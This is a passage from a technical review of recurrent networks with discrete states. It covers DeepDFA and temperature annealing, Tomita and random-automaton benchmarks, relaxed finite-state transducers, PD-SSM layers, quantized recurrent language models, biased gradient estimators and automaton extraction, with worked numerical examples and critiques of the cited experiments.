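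The result is a probabilistic automaton, as in a network that samples its centroids, but DeepDFA passes the whole distribution over states to the next step instead of sampling one state.

### The running example by hand

Take "no 000" with its states A to D. Suppose that in every row, the correct next state has a score of ln 7 ≈ 1.95 and the other three have a score of 0. At τ = 1, the matrix for the symbol 0 is:

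| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The matrix for the symbol 1 has its 0.7 under A in the first three rows and under D in the last. Let the acceptance probabilities be 0.9 for A, B and C and 0.1 for D. The network then processes 0001 as follows:

| String so far | A | B | C | D | Acceptance |
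|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 00 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 000 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0001 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The soft network rejects 000 but accepts 0001, even though the largest entry in every row is correct. At τ = 0.25, the same scores give the correct transition a probability of 0.9988 and each of the others 0.0004. The acceptance probability is then 0.003 after 000 and 0.004 after 0001.

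Sharpening only delays the forgetting. With these sharper matrices, every further 1 moves the weight on D about 0.17% of the way towards 0.25. The network accepts after 000 and roughly 660 more 1s, but the DFA that takes the largest entry in each row rejects however many 1s follow 000.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, prove that a closely related soft network can nevertheless imitate any finite-state machine on inputs of any length. Their network outputs the highest-scoring option, however small its lead. This lead shrinks at every step, so the proof needs exact arithmetic. On a real computer, the guarantee comes from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−128) rounds to 0, so a softmax with large enough gaps between its inputs produces exact 0s and 1s.

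### Sharpening and reading off the DFA

Umili and Capobianco start at τ = 1 and multiply τ by 0.999 after each epoch. Starting at a very low temperature would make the rows nearly one-hot before training had found the right entries. A high temperature also makes learning hard. In the soft matrices above, each 1 shrinks the difference between starting in D and starting in A to 60%, so after ten 1s only 0.6% of the original difference is left to learn from.

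After training, they evaluate the softmax at τ = 10⁻⁵, which picks the largest entry in each row, and minimize the resulting DFA, using no strings in either step.

Their settings don't support their claim that the model becomes a DFA during training, so that network and automaton are the same thing. Training lasts at most 200 epochs, which lowers the temperature only to 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.82. In the example, this cooling raises the leading probability only from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the sharpening during training must come from the scores growing apart. The drop in temperature from 0.82 to 10⁻⁵ hardens the model after training.

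Usually this does little harm, and Umili and Capobianco observe that the soft and hard versions become equally accurate at temperatures around 0.8. But their appendix includes exceptions. With 100 states on Tomita language 3, the soft network classified 99.3% of the training strings correctly, while the DFA classified only 90.4% correctly.

### Results on the Tomita languages

For each language, Umili and Capobianco trained on 315 to 3,423 strings of up to 30 symbols and tested on strings of 90 symbols. They tried 10, 30 and 100 states. With 10 states, all five runs on every language produced a DFA with the correct number of states and 100% accuracy, each in under a minute.

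The test accuracies alone are weak evidence that DeepDFA found the languages. For five of the languages, the test set has only 20 strings. A competing network, DFA-Generator, scored 100% on language 2 with a one-state automaton, which gives every string the same answer, so all 20 strings must have had the same label. For language 5, all 300 test strings have even length, so the number of 0s is even exactly when the number of 1s is. A two-state machine that tracks only whether the number of 0s is even would classify them all correctly. DeepDFA's perfect accuracy on the shorter training strings, together with the correct number of states, is much better evidence.

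### Larger random automata

The harder test used random DFAs with 10 to 30 states, five for each combination of size and alphabet. DeepDFA had 100 possible states, or 200 for the largest targets. The baselines were the L\* extraction of Weiss and colleagues, applied to LSTMs and GRUs, and DFA-Inductor, an exact method that uses a SAT solver. For DeepDFA and L\*, the table gives the average of the best five of ten runs.

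| Target states, symbols | DeepDFA: accuracy, states, time | L\* extraction | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 100%, 8.0, 52 s | 99.9%, 16.2, 124 s | 100%, 7.8, 42 s |
| 10, 3 | 100%, 10.6, 43 s | 97.4%, 296.1, 208 s | 100%, 10.0, 129 s |
| 20, 2 | 100%, 14.0, 49 s | 99.9%, 196.7, 167 s | 100%, 14.0, 245 s |
| 20, 3 | 99.9%, 18.7, 55 s | 69.5%, 389.6, 334 s | 100%, 18.4, 857 s |
| 30, 2 | 100%, 22.6, 988 s | 99.9%, 77.0, 1,216 s | out of memory |
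| 30, 3 | 100%, 28.0, 866 s | 61.7%, 372.9, 2,424 s | out of memory |

DeepDFA and the solver found automata of nearly the same size, often smaller than the nominal target, presumably because some of the randomly generated states were redundant. Keeping only the best five of the ten runs barely inflates DeepDFA's results, since its lowest average accuracy over all ten is 97.7%, for targets with ten states and two symbols.

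The poor L\* results with three symbols are due more to the networks than to the extraction. On the 30-state targets, the LSTMs and GRUs reached about 100% on the training strings but at most 68% on longer validation strings.

The running times support reasonably well the claim that DeepDFA scales better than combinatorial search. The solver's time rose twentyfold between the smallest and largest targets it completed, while DeepDFA's barely changed. DeepDFA ran on a graphics card and the solver on an ordinary processor. The solver's memory failures at 30 states are harder to interpret because the data grew too, from about 4,000 strings of up to 30 symbols to about 13,000 of up to 50. A SAT formula grows with the data as well as with the number of states, and a solver might not need all those strings. Umili and Capobianco don't report trying the solver on fewer.

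### Wrong labels and blurred symbols

They repeated the experiment after flipping 1% of the training labels. This table averages all ten runs in each condition:

| Target states, symbols | DeepDFA states, clean labels | DeepDFA, 1% flipped: accuracy, states | L\* extraction, 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 8.8 | 93.6%, 11.5 | 98.4%, 131.5 |
| 10, 3 | 11.9 | 95.1%, 37.2 | 92.0%, 290.5 |
| 20, 2 | 14.0 | 99.6%, 14.7 | 98.9%, 359.0 |
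| 20, 3 | 19.2 | 96.0%, 34.9 | 66.2%, 420.3 |
| 30, 2 | 22.6 | 99.6%, 22.6 | 98.2%, 238.9 |
| 30, 3 | 28.1 | 98.7%, 55.1 | 60.4%, 338.7 |

Accuracy stays high, but with three symbols the automata grow to about two to three times their former size. They are still good classifiers, but they aren't the true automata.

The solver failed on every noisy random target and on five of the seven noisy Tomita languages. This is expected of any exact method, because it has to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. The comparison shows that DeepDFA tolerates noise, but not that it tolerates it better than a combinatorial method designed for noisy labels.

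For noise in the symbols, Umili and Capobianco let each input be a vector of weights over the alphabet, and the network averages the transition matrices accordingly:

hₜ = Σₐ xₜ[a] · (hₜ₋₁ T[a])

When Gaussian noise was added to the one-hot symbols of the Tomita strings, DeepDFA lost accuracy more gradually than the solver. DeepDFA received the noisy symbols directly, while the solver received each one rounded to the nearest whole symbol. Again, the solver can't handle contradictory data, which a single wrong symbol can create. The experiment doesn't show how much the unrounded inputs helped, because DeepDFA wasn't also tested on the rounded symbols.

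### Too few or too many states

A network needs at least as many states as the minimal automaton to represent the language, but that minimum is not enough for training. On a random 20-state target with three symbols, Umili and Capobianco varied the number of states k from 10 to 120 and got the best results only from k = 70 upwards. Spare states probably give gradient descent more ways to reach a working table.

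Allowing too many states can also hurt when there is little data. On language 2, with 315 training strings and 1% of labels flipped, the DFAs were perfect with 10 or 30 possible states. With 100, they averaged ten states instead of three, and their test accuracy averaged 85%. On the larger random targets, however, the final number of states stayed close to the correct one even with large overestimates. The choice of k is DeepDFA's main tuning decision, and a validation set can guide it.

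### Inputs that are not symbols

A general hidden layer can take in any vector, such as a word embedding or a pixel value. DeepDFA needs one matrix per symbol, so with 100 states each symbol adds 10,000 weights. Inputs without a fixed alphabet have no matrix, so a separate network has to turn them into symbols first.

If that network gives 0 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4, even a perfectly sharp DeepDFA moves from A to a mixture of 60% B and 40% A. The transition table is still an exact DFA, but the network as a whole does not follow a single path through it.

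Later work has mostly used DeepDFA in this role with a known automaton, so there is nothing to extract. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) converts a given DFA into a network layer with fixed transitions and probabilistic inputs. In a 2026 follow-up, Umili and Capobianco allow either a known automaton or a learned one, and replace the accept-or-reject output with a choice of output symbols.

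### A relaxed controller with outside memory

Papazov and colleagues use the same kind of recurrence for a controller that operates on an unbounded grid. At each step, the controller reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves. It learns from recordings of an expert program, which include the symbols and moves but not the program's internal states.

Their *Softmax DFST* is a relaxed finite-state machine whose transition and output probabilities come from softmaxes. (DFST stands for differentiable finite-state transducer.) An ordinary DFST has the same equations but allows any real numbers in the matrices, which makes it a useful unconstrained comparison. Training used numbers of at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. The table shows how many settings reached the testing limits of 5,000 and 1,000 digits:

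| Task | Ordinary DFST | Softmax DFST |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 5 of 9 | did not fit the training data |
| Decimal multiplication | 2 of 9 | did not fit the training data |

The settings differ between the columns, so we can't use the binary rows to rank the two designs. The decimal rows show a clear drawback. Papazov and colleagues found that the softmax distributions saturated early, the gradients vanished and learning stalled.

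The size effect from DeepDFA also appears here. On both binary tasks, all five successful Softmax DFSTs had two or three times as many states as the expert program, and the three with the same number of states as the program all failed.

To sharpen a trained Softmax DFST, they continue training with a penalty of 1 − Σpᵢ² on each distribution and gradually raise its weight. The penalty is 0.48 for the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and zero only when one entry is 1. It acts on the table, so it also covers transitions that no training example uses, unlike the penalty of Aichernig and colleagues, which acts on the states that a network visits. The second-largest probabilities fell to about 10⁻⁷, and taking the largest entry in each column gave a discrete machine.

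Papazov and colleagues then proved that these machines perform binary addition and multiplication correctly on inputs of any length, and that another machine simulates every binary Turing machine on every nonempty input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. The training data can't establish correctness at every length. For binary addition, a wrong machine with 14 states, three more than the expert, matches every recording within the training lengths but fails on longer inputs.

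Clustering the hidden states of ordinary DFSTs after training also produced machines that were proved correct, including for decimal arithmetic. Recovering the algorithm therefore did not require a constrained table, though the table made extraction simpler. For both designs, extending the proof to the neural network itself requires an extra assumption. For the Softmax DFST, the assumption is that the weight outside the correct state stays below a fixed bound at every step, which fails in the example with 660 1s.

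### State-space models with discrete transitions

State-space models are recurrent networks whose update is linear in the old state, so a graphics card can compute many steps in parallel:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ) xₜ

Many state-space language models restrict their transition matrix A to be diagonal for speed, which limits the automata they can simulate. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, introduce PD-SSM, which uses A = PD instead. Each column of P has a single 1, as in the transition matrix of a DFA, and D is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with magnitudes below 1. To produce P, the network mixes several trainable matrices according to the input and selects the largest entry in each column. Training uses a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through this selection.

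*FLASH PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets each input select a single table from a trained collection. In effect, the layer learns its own alphabet, so it doesn't need a separate network to supply symbols.

Both models have discrete transitions but a continuous hidden state. D rescales the state, and the B term adds to it at every step. If B were zero and the state began with one nonzero entry, the position of that entry would follow a DFA exactly under FLASH PD-SSM's choice of tables. Training doesn't enforce this. Evaluations of both models measure accuracy, and nobody appears to have published an automaton extracted from either.

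On four small automaton tasks, with training sequences of up to 40 symbols and test sequences of up to 256, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Transitions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | nonlinear | 100.0% |
| PD-SSM | one entry per column | 98.8% |
| FLASH PD-SSM | one table from a collection | 96.3% |
| D-DE16-LNCDE | diagonal, with a dense matrix every 16th step | 83.6% |
| Complex diagonal | diagonal | 73.6% |
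| Mamba | real diagonal | 60.8% |
| Guessing | – | 35.0% |

PD-SSM's closest unconstrained counterpart uses the same linear update with dense matrices. On three further automata, both models scored 100% on sequences of up to 500 symbols, so discreteness did not reduce accuracy there. With 1,024 state entries, the dense version took almost six times as long as PD-SSM on the longest sequences timed. However, on an automaton built from the 120 permutations of five objects, PD-SSM was perfect with eight input symbols but scored 1.07% with 32, about the level of guessing.

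Replacing the hard choice with a softmax after training lowered accuracy on modular arithmetic. Zeng and colleagues' network had also lost accuracy when it was hardened after training.

Terzić and colleagues also replaced the last layer of a frozen language model, Qwen 2.5, with one PD-SSM layer. The resulting model learned to follow a 60-state automaton whose transitions were English sentences, which diagonal layers failed to do.

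General language modelling is harder. At 230 million parameters, a pure FLASH PD-SSM averaged 41.8% on eight standard tests, compared with 42.8% for DeltaNet, a state-space model with less restricted matrices, and 43.7% for a transformer. A hybrid with attention in every third layer reached 44.0%. In a three-billion-parameter hybrid, replacing eight Gated DeltaNet layers with FLASH PD-SSM layers raised the average from 58.1% to 59.7%.

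## Where a cost in accuracy comes from

A network with discrete states can lose accuracy because it has too few states for the task, because gradient descent fails to find a good set of transitions, or because the network used after training differs from the one that was trained. These causes need different fixes, and a single error rate isn't enough to tell them apart.

### What k states can carry

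A state that takes one of k values carries at most log₂ k bits from one step to the next, so a state chosen from 50 centroids carries at most about 5.6 bits. Remembering a sequence of ten symbols from an eight-symbol alphabet takes 10 × 3 = 30 bits, or about a billion states. A network with 50 states could store the first symbol exactly, which takes eight states, but not the first two, which take 64.

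Wang and Niepert gave this copying task to their LSTMs, which had between five and 20 centroids. A hard choice among the centroids could have carried at most 4.3 of the 30 bits. Most of the rest presumably went through the unrestricted cell state.

Thirty two-valued units would have enough patterns for the copying task, but nobody could read a transition table with a billion rows.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem gives the minimum number of states a DFA needs to recognize a language. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if, for every continuation, the resulting strings are both in the language or both outside it. The minimal DFA has exactly one state for each group of equivalent beginnings, and a language is regular only if the number of groups is finite. A DFA with fewer states would send two beginnings that are not equivalent to the same state. It would then give the same result for both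 after every continuation, and at least one of those results would be wrong.

For "no 000", the beginnings 1, 0, 00 and 000 all differ in this sense, so no training method can produce a correct machine with three states. For palindromes over 26 letters, any two different words of the same length need different states, because adding the reverse of one word makes a palindrome only when it follows that word. Five-letter words alone require almost 12 million states.

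Natural text has a similar problem. If a story establishes 20 independent yes-or-no facts and a later sentence may depend on any of them, an automaton needs about a million states to track those facts alone. But the theorem applies only to perfect answers. Most next words depend on only a little of the preceding text, so accuracy may fall gradually as the number of states is reduced. A task such as judging the tone of a review may need few states even though the text is complicated.

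A robot experiment shows how much the required memory depends on the task. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate an expert that sees only part of its situation. They extended the same kind of argument to such tasks, where two histories can share a state if the expert acts the same way now and after every continuation that could follow both. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never affected the expert's choices. The required memory while grasping was therefore zero bits, and the trained networks carried at most 0.1 bits.

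### Quantized states in language models

Recent language models provide a test of coarser states at a much larger scale. Some replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, each of which updates a matrix of numbers after every token. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, rounded these matrices after every update, without retraining the models. The table gives the median rise in the prediction loss per token, compared with 32-bit states:

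| Model | 6 bits per entry | 5 bits on average | 4 bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.825 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.763 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.056 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.825 means the correct token gets less than half its former probability. The five-bit version uses six bits for the half of the state that fades most slowly and four for the rest. On two of the three models, it does nearly as well as using six bits throughout, which suggests that precision matters most in the parts of the state that have to last.

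Rounding the states to eight bits reduced accuracy only slightly on most tests, but the losses were larger on tasks with long answers. On competition mathematics, which had the longest answers, Qwen fell from 82.3% to 79.5% and Nemotron from 51.2% to 48.4%. On school-level word problems, Qwen rose from 95.9% to 96.4%.

None of these models is close to a readable automaton, because a single 100 × 100 matrix with four bits per entry has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The experiment shows that language models tolerate moderately coarse states, but it gives little evidence about a model with 50 states or one trained with rounding.

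### Gradients through a choice of state

Even when the network has enough states, training has to find the right transitions between them. The gradient of a hard choice is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs either a softened choice or a substitute gradient.

Consider a softmax between two states whose scores differ by g. The first state gets the weight

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

and differentiating with respect to g gives

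dα/dg = α(1 − α)/τ

At a tie this slope is 1/(4τ), so it grows as the temperature falls. Away from a tie, α approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast, so the factor α(1 − α) shrinks far more quickly than 1/τ grows. As the temperature falls, the gradient is therefore useful only in a narrower band around the tie.

The effect compounds over time. Suppose the network has to hold one bit, and the next gap is w(2α − 1), with w set so that the gap stays at 1. Going back one step multiplies the gradient by 2w · α(1 − α)/τ:

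| Temperature | Slope at a tie | Slope at a gap of 1 | Gradient left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.071 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |

A state that corrects small disturbances keeps the memory stable, but it also makes the gradient vanish, because the gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance and the correction makes that effect die out. When an LSTM's forget gate is close to 1, its cell state passes changes on almost undiminished, which keeps the gradient from vanishing but also means that errors aren't corrected.

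One remedy is to start at a high temperature and lower it slowly. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) trains a network to express programs as discrete tokens and varies only how long the temperature takes to fall. All runs ended at the same temperature and lasted 100,000 steps. Accuracy was 0% when the temperature fell over the first 1,000 steps, 41% over 5,000, and 100% over 10,000 or more. The fast-cooled runs had most of their training left after cooling but never recovered. The model isn't a recurrent automaton, but it makes its discrete choices with the same Gumbel softmax as some of the state-regularized networks.

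The other remedy, the straight-through estimator, keeps the choice hard and takes the slope from a softmax, usually at temperature 1, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) sets out. This slope doesn't vanish so quickly, but it is biased. Suppose a network picks state 1 with probability p and state 0 otherwise, and the loss is (D − 0.6)², where D is the state it picked. State 1 costs 0.16 and state 0 costs 0.36, so p should rise to 1. The estimator looks only at the slope of the loss at the chosen state, which is 0.8 at state 1 and −1.2 at state 0. On average this gives

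0.8p − 1.2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.2

Above p = 0.6 the result is positive, so training pushes p back down. p settles at 0.6, and the network keeps making the worse choice 40% of the time.

With Gumbel noise and a low temperature, the gradient instead comes almost entirely from near-ties, where both states are equally likely, so the average slope is (0.8 − 1.2)/2 = −0.2. This equals the difference in loss between the two states only because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, some bias can remain at any temperature, as *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) also argues. Near-ties are rare, so single estimates become very noisy. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured this in simulations with many steps. At a temperature of 0.1, the estimates were right on average but varied wildly. At 1, they were steady but moved further from the true gradient with every step. A temperature of 0.5 was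 a good compromise.

A biased gradient can still be good enough for training. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that training needs only a direction that lowers the loss, and reports that straight-through gradients provided one in all its applications. Zeng and colleagues' networks also learned their automata with a substitute slope, though training took somewhat longer.

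Li and colleagues' results suggest that the training signal often matters more than capacity. Their network passes on only the nearest entry of a learned list and is trained with a straight-through estimator. In one task, it had to remember two cues while a robot waited. With the longest wait (20 steps), at most one of eight runs succeeded, and longer training didn't help. When they temporarily trained the network to also predict the expert's later actions from its current state, all eight runs succeeded with the same 16 states. Even with this added objective, the network failed on a standard maze task with a delay of 100 steps.

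### States that training never uses

A network can also have enough states available but use too few of them. If training uses only six of 50 centroids, the state carries at most 2.6 bits.

Mixtures already give unused centroids almost no gradient. With a hard choice of the nearest centroid, the usual training rule moves only the chosen one, so a centroid that is never nearest gets no gradient at all. It stays where it started unless the hidden vectors happen to move towards it.

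Spare states make this less likely to matter. Li and colleagues tested a task that needs eight states and ran 24 networks for each size of list:

| States available | Successful runs of 24 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 |
| 24 | 23 |

A toy calculation gives a similar pattern. If each centroid starts in one of eight regions at random and never leaves it, eight centroids cover all the regions only 0.2% of the time, 16 cover them 31% of the time, and 24 cover them 70% of the time. Real centroids move, which may be why the trained networks did better.

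The successful networks carried about three bits on average, so they hardly used the extra capacity. DeepDFA and the relaxed controllers of Papazov and colleagues also trained better with more states than they needed. So a poor result with the minimal number of states is weak evidence that the task requires more states.

### Soft training and hard use

Many networks train with soft choices and run with hard ones. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates three gaps that affect such a network. They are easiest to see with invented error rates:

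| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Best possible soft network | 6% |
| Soft network that training found | 8% |
| Same network after hardening | 13% |
| Best possible hard network | 10% |

The training gap is 8 − 6 = 2 points. The relaxation gap is 6 − 10 = −4 points, and it cannot be positive because every hard network is also a soft one. The discretization gap is 13 − 8 = 5 points. The three gaps add up to 3 points, which is how far the hardened network falls behind the best hard one.

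The usual comparison of accuracy before and after hardening measures only the discretization gap. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since here even the best hard network is 2 points worse than the trained soft one. A gap of zero doesn't prove success either, because a different hard network might be more accurate.

The discretization gap can change which network scores higher. The soft version of Bührer and colleagues' translation network scored 5.00 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while an ordinary recurrent network scored 4.59. The hardened version scored 4.39.

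Making discrete choices during training removes most of the mismatch between the network being trained and its discretized version. *Mind the Gap* (2025) does this for logic gate networks without recurrence, by adding Gumbel noise to the gate weights and using the gate with the highest sum. But this makes the gradients biased again, so accuracy that would have been lost in discretization can be lost in training instead.

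### Parity and counting in cycles

Several methods had trouble with Tomita languages 5 and 6, which require counting in cycles. In such languages, every symbol can change whether the string is accepted, and parity is the simplest case.

Partial solutions to parity are no more accurate than guessing. On random strings of ten symbols, a rule that reads only the first five is right exactly 50% of the time. For "no 000", a rule that rejects a string if 000 appears in the first five symbols and otherwise accepts it is right 74% of the time. Gradient descent can therefore improve a network for "no 000" gradually, but for parity it gets almost no signal until the network handles nearly every symbol.

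A two-state machine that makes the wrong transition with probability e at each step shows how fast the signal disappears. Its accuracy on strings of length n is

½ · (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)

With e = 0.3, this is 70% for one symbol, 53% for three and 50.005% for ten. Such a machine can learn from short strings but learns practically nothing from long ones. A label after every symbol helps for the same reason.

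*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer have difficulty learning the parity of any fixed set of input bits by gradient descent. The gradients are exponentially small in the number of bits at nearly all settings of the weights, so noisy gradient descent from a standard random start behaves almost like a random walk. The difficulty is in training, since a network with one more hidden unit than there are bits in the set can represent the parity.

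Training can stall even when there are no false solutions to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies models that combine n bits pairwise in a tree. For parity, it proves that a path downhill always exists, but that from a certain half-learned point, a small move of size t lowers the loss by roughly tⁿᐟ² at most. With 20 bits and t = 0.1, the loss falls by at most about 10⁻¹⁰.

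Neither proof covers recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step and can learn the rule from short strings. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* trained an ordinary recurrent network on all strings of up to ten symbols, and the network then computed parity correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

Discreteness is therefore not the main cause of the difficulty. Wang and Niepert's plain GRU also failed on languages 5 and 6, while two discrete designs, DeepDFA and the one-hot network of Aichernig and colleagues, could learn both. Very sharp choices could still make learning harder, because they shrink a gradient that is already tiny. Testing this would require training the same network on the same strings at several temperatures, with many runs at each.

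### When discreteness helps

On long strings, discrete states can improve accuracy by preventing drift, but only if the correct states are among the allowed values, as they are in an automaton. In a language model, the correct state usually lies between two allowed values, so each rounding adds an error. Nazari and colleagues found that errors from ordinary rounding at different steps tend to reinforce each other. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, reduced the loss of accuracy in all three language models at six and eight bits.

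Few states also help when there are few examples. With two symbols and a fixed start state, k states allow k²ᵏ transition tables and 2ᵏ choices of accepting states, which makes about a million machines for k = 4. A standard bound in learning theory states that if a learner finds one of N candidate machines that fits m random examples, its error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

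For an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the bound requires 337 strings for a machine with four states and about 8,600 for one with 50. Experiments often needed fewer, since the bound covers the worst case. The bound assumes that some machine with k states fits the data and that training finds it. It applies only to strings from the same distribution as the training strings, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on longer ones.

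The same advantage can appear outside formal languages. In robot manipulation, *Remember what you did?* (2026) replaces the memory's hidden vector with the nearest vector from a learned set before passing it to the part that chooses actions. The robot generalized worse when that part received the continuous vector instead, apparently because the part could then rely on fine details of past movements.

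### A fair test of the cost

A fair test would start with four versions of the same network: an ordinary one, one trained and run with soft states, that soft network after hardening, and one trained with hard states throughout. The difference in accuracy between the first and second is the effect of the added parts, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of training with soft states but running with hard ones. The difference between the first and fourth is the total loss in accuracy from discrete training.

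A fair comparison requires the same tuning effort for each version. Wang and Niepert chose their general settings to give the plain networks the best performance, and for the regularized networks they tuned the starting values and the number of centroids. Wang and colleagues describe the same approach in the journal article that reports the near-discrete versions. Choosing the general settings to suit the plain networks makes the gains from mixtures more convincing, but the poor results of the near-discrete versions may overstate the loss of accuracy.

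The discrete state must also be the only memory. Li and colleagues read a discrete code from a GRU that kept its continuous hidden state, in a task that requires two bits. The code carried only 1.06 bits because the GRU stored the rest in its continuous state.

Results should include failed runs, with a success rate reported next to the average accuracy of all runs. Estimating the success rate precisely takes many runs, since even 15 successes in 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 43% and 79%. Accuracy should be reported separately for strings like those in training and for much longer ones, because discrete states may lower accuracy on the former and raise it on the latter.

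To find out whether errors come from having too few states or from training, one can repeat the test with more states and also start some networks from an automaton known to be correct. If the error stays high from a random start but a network that starts from the correct automaton keeps that automaton, there are enough states and training is failing to find the solution. Li and colleagues come closest to such a test, since they work with known minimum requirements, do many runs and report all failures. But the continuous networks they use for comparison also differ in size. On the maze task, small continuous networks failed too, while a GRU with 128 units was more reliable, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the discrete state.

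## Whether discrete training changes what a network learns

An automaton read off a discretely trained network describes that network, but it may not describe the network that ordinary training would have produced from the same data. Ordinary networks may already compute with nearly discrete states, in which case the discreteness constraint only makes these states visible. Alternatively, the constraint may lead training to a different solution, in which case the automaton could be wrong about the ordinary network.

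The difference matters to anyone using discrete training to find out how ordinary recurrent networks work, but much less to someone who only wants the automaton or plans to use the constrained network itself.

### Three levels of sameness

Two networks can be "the same" in three increasingly demanding senses:

1. They give the same outputs on short strings, such as those in the training data.
2. They give the same outputs on strings of every length.
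3. They also sort histories into the same states, where a history is the string read so far.

The second level doesn't imply the third. A correct network must use different states for histories in different Myhill-Nerode equivalence classes, but it may use several states for one class. For example, a parity network that also stores the last symbol has four states instead of two and gives the same answers. Minimization removes such differences, so a match between two minimized automata shows only that the networks are the same at the second level.

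Parity also shows how networks can agree on short strings and differ on longer ones. Suppose a network should accept strings with an even number of 1s, and compare three designs:

- The leaky network has one hidden unit that starts at 1. Each 0 multiplies it by 0.9 and each 1 multiplies it by −0.9. The network accepts if the unit is above 0.2.
- The rounded network has the same weights, but after every symbol it sets the unit to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer.
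- The counting network has 16 states and counts the 1s from 0 to 15. It accepts at even counts, and any further 1s leave it at 15.

| Network | Strings of up to 15 symbols | Sixteen 1s | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | all correct | rejects (wrong) | 31 |
| Rounded | all correct | accepts (right) | 2 |
| Counting | all correct | rejects (wrong) | 16 |

The leaky unit's value is ±0.206 after 15 symbols and ±0.185 after 16, so the network rejects all strings of 16 or more symbols. The unit's sign still gives the right parity, so rounding alone fixes the network. Rounding can't fix the counting network, because its states are already exact.

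This suggests testing a network that fails on long strings by removing the accumulated error at each step, without retraining. If the network then succeeds, it had learned the right rule, and accumulated error had put it in the wrong state. A continued failure is harder to interpret, because the correction may have moved the hidden state to the wrong points.

Trained networks can fail in the same way. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), which studies languages of infinite strings, describes two networks that had perfect accuracy on strings like those in training but had not learned the true language. As training went on, one network's accuracy on strings of 512 symbols fell from 100% to 50%, and the other's swung between those two values.

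### States that merge during ordinary training

Some of the best evidence for the first reading comes from networks trained without constraints. Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each Tomita language, with a label after every symbol. To extract an automaton, they ran the trained network on new strings of ten symbols and built a prefix tree, storing the network's accept-or-reject output and hidden vector at each node. They merged two nodes if the outputs matched and the cosine similarity of the vectors was above 0.99. With 300 of these strings, the method gave the correct DFA in every run for languages 1 to 6 and in three of five runs for language 7.

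The networks reached 100% accuracy on strings of 200 symbols within one or two epochs, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more. On languages 1 to 6, the merged automata tended to shrink during this extra training, though they sometimes grew suddenly. For language 6, the network was as accurate at epoch 2 as at epoch 20, but extracting a correct automaton took far fewer strings at epoch 20.

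Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively attribute this to saturation, in which the weights keep growing and push the tanh units towards −1 and 1. In the limit of infinite weights, such a network is a finite automaton. They also prove a condition under which merging is safe. For 100 units and a cosine of 0.99, the condition requires each hidden vector, scaled to length 1, to lie within about 0.03 of its saturated version. They found it unnecessary to measure this in practice, so it is unclear whether their networks met the condition.

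An automaton can shrink because redundant states have merged, or because the vectors within each state have moved closer together, so that fewer pairs miss the cosine threshold. In the second case, the network would still have the same set of states, with less error.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe watched states merge during training. They trained a network of 100 ReLU units to compute parity on every string of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each epoch. They counted two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. The automaton first grew into a complete tree of the training strings. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and once the automaton was finite, the network became accurate on all string lengths at once. The average distance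 between hidden vectors increased throughout, so the merging wasn't just the whole space contracting.

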